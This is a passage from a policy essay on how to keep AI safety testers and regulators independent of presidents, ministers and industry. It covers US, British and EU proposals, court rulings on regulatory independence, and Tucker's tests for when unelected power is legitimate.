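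The same analysis suggests quorums and supermajority votes, which could force a president's appointees to win support from the other party's members. Suppose a five-member AI commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to act. The president's party would need at least one opposition vote. If he dismissed the two opposition members, the remaining three could not act. This would restrain a president who wanted to use the commission against a disfavoured company, but one who wanted no oversight would be content with a paralysed commission.

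Within the executive branch, Congress may have the best chance of protecting a lower-ranking official. Before Slaughter, the Court accepted protection from dismissal for some "inferior officers", officials who work under someone the president has appointed. Those officers had limited duties and no power to make policy. Slaughter did not expressly overrule the cases that protected them, and the director of a testing centre fits their description fairly well. Congress could therefore try to forbid the Commerce Secretary from dismissing CAISI's director without cause. However, the government's lawyer told the Court that the president's reasoning also applies to such officials. A director who gained the power to block releases would also be harder to defend as an inferior officer.

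Even then, the staff might lack protection from dismissal. Gorsuch mentions a 2026 regulation that removes the ordinary protection from tens of thousands more federal posts. The White House could put pressure on the people who run an institute's tests even if its director were secure.

Congress could also place a testing institute outside the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and under an earlier ruling those functions include investigating and informing. A congressional institute could test models, question developers and publish what it found, but it could not fine a company or stop a release. Its place outside the executive branch would matter, because Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters but is part of the executive branch.

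Congress would replace the president as the main source of political pressure on such an institute, and security agencies might refuse to share secrets with it. The boundary between the legislative and executive branches is also in dispute. Trump has tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. The Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit without deciding whether he had the power to dismiss her.

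### A president's public promise

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, accepts most of this account of the law but still wants a strong federal regulator. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a body of perhaps five members that could make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can legally make the commission independent. If it can't, he suggests, the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause.

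No court would enforce a president's promise, as Sunstein acknowledges. The promise would resemble the public understandings with central bankers in Canada and Australia, but without investors ready to punish a breach. Trump has already rejected the convention that presidents leave independent agencies alone, and a later president would not have made the promise.

The Senate could strengthen the president's promise by refusing to confirm any commissioner until he put it in writing, and by holding up replacements if he broke it. The president could also exempt the commission from his 2025 order on White House review, as he did with monetary policy, so that breaking the promise would at least require a new published order. These measures would work best with a president who wanted the commission to function, because one who disliked it could leave the seats empty.

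A promise of this kind would restrain presidential pressure a little, but would not remove it or replace it with industry pressure. Sunstein also raises the possibility that AI companies might fund the commission, though he does not commit to it. Such funding would add some dependence on industry.

### A private board on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the SEC, the stock market regulator, supervises it. Several people now want a similar body for AI. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

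Under Google's proposal, developers would submit frontier models for testing up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but the government would later require participation for any model released in the United States.

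Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, gives the fullest design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He assumes that after Slaughter the president controls any federal supervisor, so the independence would come from the private board. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board, not the president, could remove them.

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so neither could fill the seats alone. Companies that sell computing power would fund the body through a charge, which they would pass on to their customers. It would then be harder for a single developer to threaten the body's income than if each developer paid directly.

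Thomas concedes that Congress could do much of this with an ordinary agency, by paying high salaries, charging the industry and putting company experts on technical committees. He doubts that Congress would, because legislators don't write laws that pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that skilled AI engineers can earn. This is a practical argument for a private body, and it would hold even if Congress could still protect regulators from dismissal.

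The private board would be less independent of the president than it looks. Private bodies may not make binding law on their own, so a government supervisor must approve the board's rules. In Thomas's design, the supervisor could also veto new governors, approve the budget, edit rules and write its own if the board failed to act. The president can dismiss the people who hold those powers. He could not easily order the board to reach a particular finding, but he could have the supervisor reject a rule based on a finding he opposed.

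A court might also decide that a nominally private regulator is really part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of an accounting oversight board as government officers, although Congress had set it up as a private non-profit, and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. The SEC appointed that board's members, which made it look more governmental than FINRA. Thomas avoids this problem for later appointments, but he suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. The more say Congress and the supervisor have in choosing the board, the easier it is to argue that the president must be able to dismiss its members.

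Of the proposals, this one most clearly replaces pressure from the president with pressure from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it with credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe", though AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that the public governors' interests may change over time, so the number of seats they hold is not enough to ensure independence.

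This problem is worse in AI because so few companies lead the field. FINRA oversees thousands of firms with differing interests, but Thomas's initial threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training covers only a handful of models. He argues that each developer would want its rivals examined closely. But if all the leading developers disliked the same costly test, there would be few other members to outvote them.

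A FINRA for AI would also handle much more dangerous information than FINRA does, and its early access to every leading model would attract spies. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a risk that it would become an arm of the intelligence services but lack their safeguards. If security agencies controlled what it could publish, the president would regain much of the influence that the private board was meant to remove.

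### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the House of Representatives, would rely on licensed private verifiers. Unlike in the FINRA model, several organisations could do the checking, and no single board would run them all. A president who disliked one verifier's findings would still have to deal with the other verifiers.

The president would keep some influence through verifiers' licences. A federal official who grants or withdraws a licence is applying the law to a private party, which is executive power as Roberts defines it. The president could therefore dismiss an official who refused to withdraw a troublesome verifier's licence. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for withdrawal and letting the verifier appeal to a court.

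The danger from industry depends mainly on who chooses and pays the verifier. If developers do, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one, a problem credit-rating agencies had. Paying verifiers from a common fund and assigning them at random would stop developers from choosing or directly paying their own. Without a similar arrangement, using private verifiers would replace much of the presidential pressure with commercial pressure, which competition between verifiers could make stronger than it would be on a single board.

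### Giving CAISI a legal duty to test

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the least vulnerable to Slaughter, because writing CAISI's present work into law does not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal. The centre would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, so the bill would do little to reduce presidential pressure.

Industry pressure would also stay much the same, because CAISI depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. Congress could reduce both kinds of pressure by setting a publication deadline, giving CAISI a legal right of access to models, and requiring the Commerce Secretary to consult it before restricting a model. The Court's ruling would not affect these measures.

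### Sending orders to halt a model to a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would put orders to halt a model before a federal judge. Judges have stronger protection from removal than any regulator ever had, because the Constitution lets them keep their posts during good behaviour, and Slaughter does not affect them. A judge would also have to give reasons, which would help other developers learn what the government considers dangerous.

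This would have mattered in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Secretary forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Under a procedure like the one in Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to present evidence to someone the president could not dismiss. CAISI's tests would probably have carried more weight in court than they did in the contest between Trump's advisers.

A judge can refuse to halt a model but can't start the case. Roberts wrote that the discretion to seek relief in court lies "at the very core of executive authority", so officials who answer to the president would decide which models to challenge. The procedure protects developers from a president who wants to stop a safe model, but does nothing about a president who wants to release a dangerous one. Most of the case for independence rests on that second temptation. Informal requests, like the one that delayed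 GPT-5.6, might also never reach a judge.

Companies would benefit from this procedure even if they had no influence over the judge. A large developer can afford excellent lawyers and expert witnesses, and it may be able to keep selling a model while the case continues. The government would need a way to get a short-term emergency order within hours, followed by a full hearing. Otherwise, the draft would prevent hasty decisions by the president but cause delays that favour the company.

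### State regulators

Slaughter interprets the part of the Constitution that creates the federal executive, so it does not stop a state from protecting its officials from dismissal. States have long organised their governments differently. Roberts recalls that after independence nearly every state had a weak governor who could act only with the consent of a council. A state could still give the head of an AI regulator a fixed term and protection from dismissal if its constitution allows.

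California's November 2026 recommendations follow this route, but they do not bind developers until the state enacts them. California has unusual influence because several leading developers have their headquarters there and would find it hard to give up its market. Those headquarters also make the state dependent on the developers for jobs and tax revenue.

The president could not dismiss a state regulator's officials, but he would still have some influence over it. Federal agencies could withhold classified information about threats, and the White House could ask developers not to cooperate, as it reportedly did with Britain's AISI. Congress could also pass a law that overrides the state's rules. Pressure from industry would probably grow, because a company can threaten to move staff and investment to another state much more easily than to leave the United States. The governor could also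 put pressure on the regulator unless the law guarded against it.

### The votes after November 2026

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. A bill needs a majority in the House, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach those numbers.

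Gorsuch points out that the veto also makes it hard for Congress to take power back, which he calls a ratchet effect. Congress can give a regulator authority with ordinary majorities and the president's signature. If a later Congress thinks the president is abusing that authority and passes a bill to remove it, he can veto the bill. Democrats therefore have a reason to hesitate before giving a new AI regulator power to block models while Trump can dismiss its leaders. Republicans who trust him with that power may worry about the next Democratic president.

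The parties could more easily agree on a law that requires testing and publication but gives no one new power over releases. Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Congress has its best chance if it attaches these requirements to a spending bill, because the president needs those bills to keep the government running. Congress often does this, but he could still refuse to sign, and CAISI is a small issue to risk a shutdown over.

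None of the proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all its unfinished bills lapse.

| Proposal | Stage reached | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Bill in Congress | Passage by 3 January, or reintroduction |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, H.R. 9925 | Passage by 3 January, or reintroduction |
| Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for CAISI | Draft by a Republican and a Democrat | Introduction and passage, then a separate vote to provide the money |
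| Anthropic's bill | Company's draft | A member of Congress has to introduce it |
| FINRA-style body | White House review, reported in July 2026 | A statute, if its rules are to bind developers |
| Sunstein's commission | Published proposal | A statute, then a promise from the president |
| California's recommendations | Published in November 2026 | State legislation |

Trump could start one of these without Congress. Thomas suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. They could write testing guidelines together without breaking competition law, and federal departments could buy only from companies that followed them. A president could set this up in months, but he or a successor could withdraw it. No independent board would exist in law to stop the government,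 or the developers who helped write the guidelines, from weakening them.

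## What would Britain and the European Union put into law?

British law has no counterpart to *Trump v. Slaughter*. No court in Britain can strike down an act of Parliament for limiting a minister's power to dismiss an official, so Parliament could protect the head of an AI body as strongly as it wished. The European Union already has case law on the independence of regulators, because its highest court has ruled three times against governments that interfered with their data protection authorities. Yet no law protects Britain's AISI from ministers, or the EU's AI Office from the politicians who lead the European Commission.

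### The promise to put AISI in statute

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That September, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports that the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with some independence from the department that funds it. In January 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review it had commissioned. The response promised to make AISI a statutory body, according to *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, which campaigns for strict controls on AI.

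Ministers later described their commitment more loosely. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that the government was committed to ensuring that AISI "has the ability to deliver on its responsibilities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A minister could meet that commitment by giving AISI a decent budget, without any legislation. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament). When the Lords debated AI in June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament).

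In July the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day in office. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The article also relays a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave in response to random reorganisations. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes the move as part of a wider transfer of AI policy to the centre of government. The move probably increased AISI's influence, but the Prime Minister could make it without a vote in Parliament. If AISI had been a separate legal body, he could still have changed which minister was responsible for it, but its staff would have kept the same employer.

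By September the government would say only that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan (2026), by then the AI minister, wrote this in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee. In October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

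On 30 November Burnham gave the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, four principles for AI safety: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks, independent checks on how developers manage them, and AI that serves good purposes. Byrne (2026), the committee member who questioned him, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. None of the principles concerns AISI's legal status. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Companies may decline the offer. AISI still has no basis in statute, almost two years after the promise that ControlAI cites.

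### Three designs for a British body

In a 2024 paper written with contributors from industry, universities and campaign groups, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called for a law that would make AISI independent but give it no power over companies. AISI would have "operational freedom and limited political control" and would develop ways to test models, promote international standards and help private evaluators. Developers would remain responsible for showing that their models were safe. The think tank argued that companies share models with AISI because they respect its expertise and need not fear a penalty, and that AISI would lose their trust if it gained regulatory powers.

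The paper also warned ministers not to repeat the failure of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body on data and AI that was supposed to become independent but never did. The paper said this made the Centre less effective, and suggested a better model in the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information. The Guardian has been independent of the health department by statute since 2019. Health bodies must take the Guardian's guidance into account, but enforcement is left to the separate data protection regulator. The Health Secretary still appoints the Guardian, so a minister would also choose the head of an AISI built on the same model.

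The case against regulatory powers was stronger in 2024 than it is now. It depended on companies continuing to cooperate as long as AISI posed no threat to them, but the September 2026 dispute over access showed that this was not enough to secure their cooperation. An arm's-length AISI without regulatory powers would still have needed ministers to negotiate on its behalf.

ControlAI would make AISI the regulator. Its proposal would require licences for three activities: training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, running a data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and building applications on a licensed model. A data centre performing 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The licences would therefore cover many data centres too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and each refusal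 would give a company a reason to complain to a minister.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. ControlAI calls the regulator independent but places it "under" the science department, which no longer exists. ControlAI does not say who would appoint the Board, how long members would serve or whether a minister could overrule them. A minister who disliked the Board's decisions might therefore be able to replace its members. Control over these appointments would be much more valuable than control over those at a testing institute, because the Board could shut down models.

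Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since taken two other proposals from the group to Parliament, and both rely more on ministers. In May 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a Secretary of State turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*). His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in September, would ban AI that could make human authorities ineffective and so seriously damage national security (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). It would also empower the government to monitor and restrict steps towards such a system.

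One advantage of giving a minister this kind of emergency power is that Parliament could question the person who decides whether to cut off services that many people use. But the power does not help when the minister wants to keep a dangerous system running.

The third design comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to test models, compulsory incident reports and any power to stop a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

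Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This resembles monetary policy, where the government sets the goal and the Bank of England chooses the instruments.

| | Tony Blair Institute | ControlAI | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AISI, as an adviser set up by statute | AISI, as a regulator | A new regulator alongside AISI |
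| Who appoints its head | A minister, if the law copied the National Data Guardian | Not specified | Not covered in SCL's account |
| Who directs it | Itself, with "limited political control" | A Board, though the regulator sits under a department | Ministers set the limits, and the regulator applies them |
| Who may halt a model | Not AISI; perhaps ministers, then a later regulator | The Board | The regulator |

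The committee pays much more attention to pressure from companies than from ministers. Its witnesses included former employees of AI companies, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. All ten gaps concern what developers may do or what the state can't yet make them do, rather than ministers pressuring the regulator. The report states that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The recommendations, as SCL describes them, specify the regulator's powers but no protection from dismissal or instruction.

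There is a good democratic argument for letting ministers set the limits, since unelected experts have no special claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. That argument is weaker if ministers can change a limit while the regulator is examining a particular model. Suppose the limit forbids any model that gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the regulator is about to block a release for that reason. A minister who could redefine "substantial" that week could let the release go ahead without giving the regulator an order. The committee does say that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, which would at least make such a change visible.

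A second weakness is that the regulator would rely on technical evidence from AISI, which would still be inside the Cabinet Office. Ministers could respect the regulator's independence and still influence its decisions by telling AISI what to test. Parliament could deal with this by also adopting the Blair Institute's design, creating a protected regulator and a protected testing institute in the same bill. It would then have to pay for both. As of 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators with AI.

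The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel also chairs and whose members come from both houses, prefers one independent oversight body with a statutory basis. The body would write codes of practice and could penalise companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's concerns include systems that profile prisoners and scan faces in public places (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)). Public authorities use many of these systems, so the body would often investigate the government, and its independence from ministers would matter even more than if it oversaw only developers.

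Government departments normally reply to a Commons committee within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be expected in January 2027. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham on 30 November that the four principles echoed many of the committee's own. Burnham's principle of independent checks resembles one of the committee's demands. But in the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham spoke of starting a conversation about "global guardrails" and did not take up the proposal for a British regulator.

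### Where the parties stand

The main parties agree that AISI is useful. Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating "a global asset". Mark Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, told the Lords in June that the institute was something Britain was doing well. Harper also said he did not want a single AI regulator and preferred existing regulators to follow a common set of principles, weighing them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament).

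Members of the same party disagree about regulation as much as the parties disagree with each other. The committee behind *Guardrails for growth* has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. A Labour government rejected an emergency shutdown power that a Labour MP had proposed and the Conservative MPs George Freeman and Desmond Swayne had supported (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net" (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

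Seventy members are a small part of a Parliament with 650 MPs and several hundred peers. Agreement on a committee also does not commit a party's leaders, who write the manifesto and decide how their MPs vote. Reform UK, which led most national opinion polls in 2025, has no member on Byrne's committee, and an agreement without Reform would not bind every party that might form the next government.

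So Britain has a consensus on keeping AISI, but none on a regulator with power to stop a release. That consensus may depend on AISI's lack of powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is following "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If AISI became a regulator, as ControlAI wants, Conservatives who share Harper's view might support it less. If the regulator were a separate body, they could oppose it and still support AISI.

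### Europe's AI Office and Article 70

The EU has already given a public body the powers that British committees are asking for. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office supervises compliance and can demand documents and test models. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

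But the AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and sits in the directorate that also promotes Europe's digital industry. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and gives the enforcement powers to the Commission itself, whose 27 members take its most important decisions collectively. One member is responsible for trade, and another for both technology policy and the AI Office's work. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the Office has strong legal independence from those governments but none from the commissioners.

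The text of the Act gives national authorities more protection. They oversee most of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them enough money, staff and technical equipment. It does not forbid ministers to give them instructions, nor does it require a fixed term for an authority's head.

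The Act is stricter about some uses by police, border and justice authorities. Governments must choose their data protection authority to supervise these uses, or another body that meets the same standard of independence. Germany's 2025 draft law, for example, gave most AI supervision to the Federal Network Agency, an existing regulator under a ministry, but created a separate independent chamber within the agency for these sensitive uses.

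Judges may read Article 70 as demanding less independence than data protection law does, because the legislators set a higher standard elsewhere in the same Act. A 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could support a stricter reading. The court ruled that Germany could not set detailed rules for its energy regulator, and it described an independent body as one that can act freely, shielded from instructions and pressure. But the energy laws in that case expressly barred the regulator from taking instructions from the government, and Article 70 contains no such ban.

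### What "complete independence" requires

A 1995 European law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". It did not explain the phrase, and the Court of Justice worked out its meaning in three cases that the Commission brought.

In Germany, regional governments supervised the authorities that checked how companies handled personal data. The governments could influence the authorities' decisions and sometimes cancel and replace them. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they inspected, and that government supervision merely kept them within the law. The Court's adviser, the advocate general, thought the Commission's case should fail.

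The Court ruled against Germany in March 2010. It held that an authority must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's. The Commission did not have to show that a government had interfered, because the risk alone could lead an authority to adjust its decisions in advance. The judges said a government might want to interfere because it had a contract with the company, wanted access to the company's data for tax or policing, or wished to protect a firm that mattered to the regional economy. All three motives could apply to a government dealing with an AI developer.

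Germany had also objected that it is undemocratic for officials to be free of ministers' control. The Court answered that a parliament can still define an authority's powers, choose its leaders or let the government choose them, and require regular reports, and that courts review the authority's decisions. Germany had to end the supervision.

Austria's case was harder, because its law already said that members of the Data Protection Commission took no instructions. Yet the member who ran its daily business was a federal official with a superior who could affect his career. The commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, which also supplied its staff. The Chancellor could ask about any aspect of the commission's work at any time. In October 2012 the Court found that these arrangements together broke EU law, although none involved an order.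 It accepted that the commission could draw its funding from a ministry's budget, as long as this did not compromise its independence. Austria replaced the commission with a new authority in 2014.

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years, but a new constitution abolished his post at the end of 2011, and another authority with a new head took over its work. The government argued that it had reformed an institution, not dismissed anyone. In April 2014 the Court held that Hungary could change the institution but had to let Jóri finish his term or find an arrangement that respected it. If a government could end a term by reorganising, every commissioner would have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

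The Hungarian case also shows that a court may rule too late to keep an official in office. The ruling came more than two years after Jóri had left and less than six months before his term would have ended, and he did not return to the post. A government that wants an official gone before a particular decision can therefore succeed even if it later loses the lawsuit.

Even so, the three rulings together make this the strongest legal model available for an AI regulator. They forbid formal orders from ministers and office arrangements that let ministers apply pressure informally. They bind national parliaments as well as ministers, since national law can't override EU law. The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights now require an independent data protection authority, so an ordinary majority in the European Parliament could not remove the requirement either.

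AISI would easily fail the Austrian test. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, which employs its staff, and its directors brief the Prime Minister. No law says that they take no instructions. EU rulings no longer bind Britain, but British data protection law kept the phrase "complete independence" after Brexit, and the King can remove the head of the data protection regulator only if both houses of Parliament ask him to. A drafter of an AI Safety and Security Bill could copy these provisions.

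The Commission won all three cases but keeps its own AI enforcer in much the same position as the Austrian authority. No rule forbids this, because the AI Act does not require the AI Office to be independent of the Commission. The EU could move the work to a separate agency. The Court has limited such transfers since 1958, when it ruled in *Meroni* that EU institutions may not hand wide political discretion to outside bodies. But in 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency keep its power to ban certain trades in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. An AI agency with power to withdraw a model would need similarly precise conditions, which are hard to write while nobody agrees on how to measure the risks.

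### Has outside pressure reached AI enforcement?

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so most of the evidence comes from how the rules were drafted and how the Commission has enforced other digital laws.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused. It published a code of practice for general-purpose models that month, and the Act's duties for those models took effect in August as planned, even though the US government had also objected to the code.

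Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. It explained, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were late. The proposal also gave industry much of the delay it had asked for. Days later, the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers in Brussels that a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on changes to their digital rules. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

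This is weak evidence about the AI Office's position. Legislators made the decision and could have done so just as easily if the Office had been a separate agency. National authorities enforce most of the postponed rules, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in force. The episode does show that the institution responsible for enforcing the Act can also propose to weaken it while negotiating over tariffs.

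A competition case is better evidence of pressure on enforcement itself. In early September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected because the United States had not yet cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission delayed the decision for several days, then fined Google €2.95 billion. President Trump threatened new tariffs in response. An authority outside the Commission would not have needed the trade commissioner's agreement, although the delay was short and the fine was large.

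The Commission has also acted against American firms when it expected retaliation. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's use of the AI model Grok, after people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Together, these cases suggest that trade disputes have affected when the Commission acts more than whether it acts. For AI, a delay can matter as much as a refusal, because a developer may release a model within days and, if it publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

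Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a delay at the AI Office. The Commission does not have to publish what the Office's staff recommended, so a case that commissioners had stopped would look the same as one that nobody had opened. The Act offers one partial remedy, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts who can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to.

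## What are the dangers of fixing independence in law now, and can drafting reduce them?

A statute could let an AI body act on such an alert without waiting for commissioners or ministers to agree. But the people who stopped a model's release would be unelected, and the companies they regulated would often know more about the technology than they did. The rules might also be out of date within a few years.

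### Can unelected officials decide which models to allow?

In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may give officials power that elected politicians can't direct from day to day. Voters can remove a government that fails without losing faith in the system of government. Tucker thinks failures by unelected officials, such as central bankers, may slowly reduce trust in the system itself, because voters can't remove those officials.

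Tucker does not think expertise is enough to justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he writes that the best reason for independence is to make a promise believable. But most of government has trouble keeping promises, so he adds further tests, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. The table applies five of them to interest rates and to a regulator that could stop the release of a frontier model. Tucker was not writing about frontier AI, so the last column extends his reasoning.

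| Tucker's test | Setting interest rates | Stopping a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a goal and monitor it | Passes, with an inflation target | Fails, since nobody has an agreed measure of tolerable risk |
| The public has fairly stable preferences about a major social cost | Passes | Passes for weapons of mass destruction, fails for many other dangers |
| Politicians have trouble keeping their promises | Passes | Passes |
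| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly passes | Doubtful, since tests can miss dangerous abilities |
| Officials don't make big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Mostly passes | Fails if they weigh safety against growth, jobs or open access |

A regulator told only to keep AI safe would have to decide how safe AI must be. Politicians could then change its policy by appointing people with different views, which is one reason Tucker wants a specific goal. *Money and Banking* finds a similar gap in American law on financial stability, and mentions Tucker's suggestion that legislators say how often they would accept a crisis like that of 2008.

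A legislature could try something similar for a single AI danger. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that more than doubles the share of untrained people who can complete a set of laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. If 5% succeeded without the model and 12% with it, the regulator would have to block the release. But a trial to measure this could take months and would have to use harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Nobody has an equivalent trial for whether a model might escape human control.

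Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, while environmental policy divides people too much to justify independence. Frontier AI falls between these cases. Hardly anyone wants models to help terrorists make weapons, but politicians disagree about how far to slow development because of less certain dangers.

An AI oversight body would also find it hard to avoid choosing who gains and who loses. Holding back a model with strong hacking skills protects hospitals that run old software, but it hurts the security firms that would have used the model to find faults. It also gives the developer's rivals time to catch up. A rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers, but a central bank can hit its target without deciding which group deserves more.

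So frontier AI clearly passes only the test about promises. But Tucker's tests are for bodies that make decisions, while AISI and CAISI only test and advise. His alternative to delegation is an expert body that advises politicians in public. A law that secured the head's job and the body's right to publish would create such a body and help voters judge what ministers did with its advice. The democratic objection is therefore weak against an independent tester, though it is strong against an independent regulator with wide discretion.

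Supporters of a regulator can add that control by ministers is not always very democratic in practice. When the Commerce Secretary's letter forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, the public did not know what standard the company had failed to meet, so voters could not hold the Secretary responsible for that standard.

### Will the law still fit the technology?

Laws on frontier AI often apply to models above a certain size, usually measured by the computing power used in training. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of these thresholds became outdated almost at once. Legislators had chosen them before the appearance of reasoning models, which developers improve through extensive further training after the main phase. Ball writes that the thresholds would not have covered some of these models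 that were plainly at the frontier.

Ball also puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. If that means developers need a quarter as much computing power each year for the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 6 × 10²³ in two years. A threshold of 10²⁵, the figure in ControlAI's licensing proposal, would then miss models as capable as those that worried legislators when they chose it. As computing became cheaper, smaller firms would also start to cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier.

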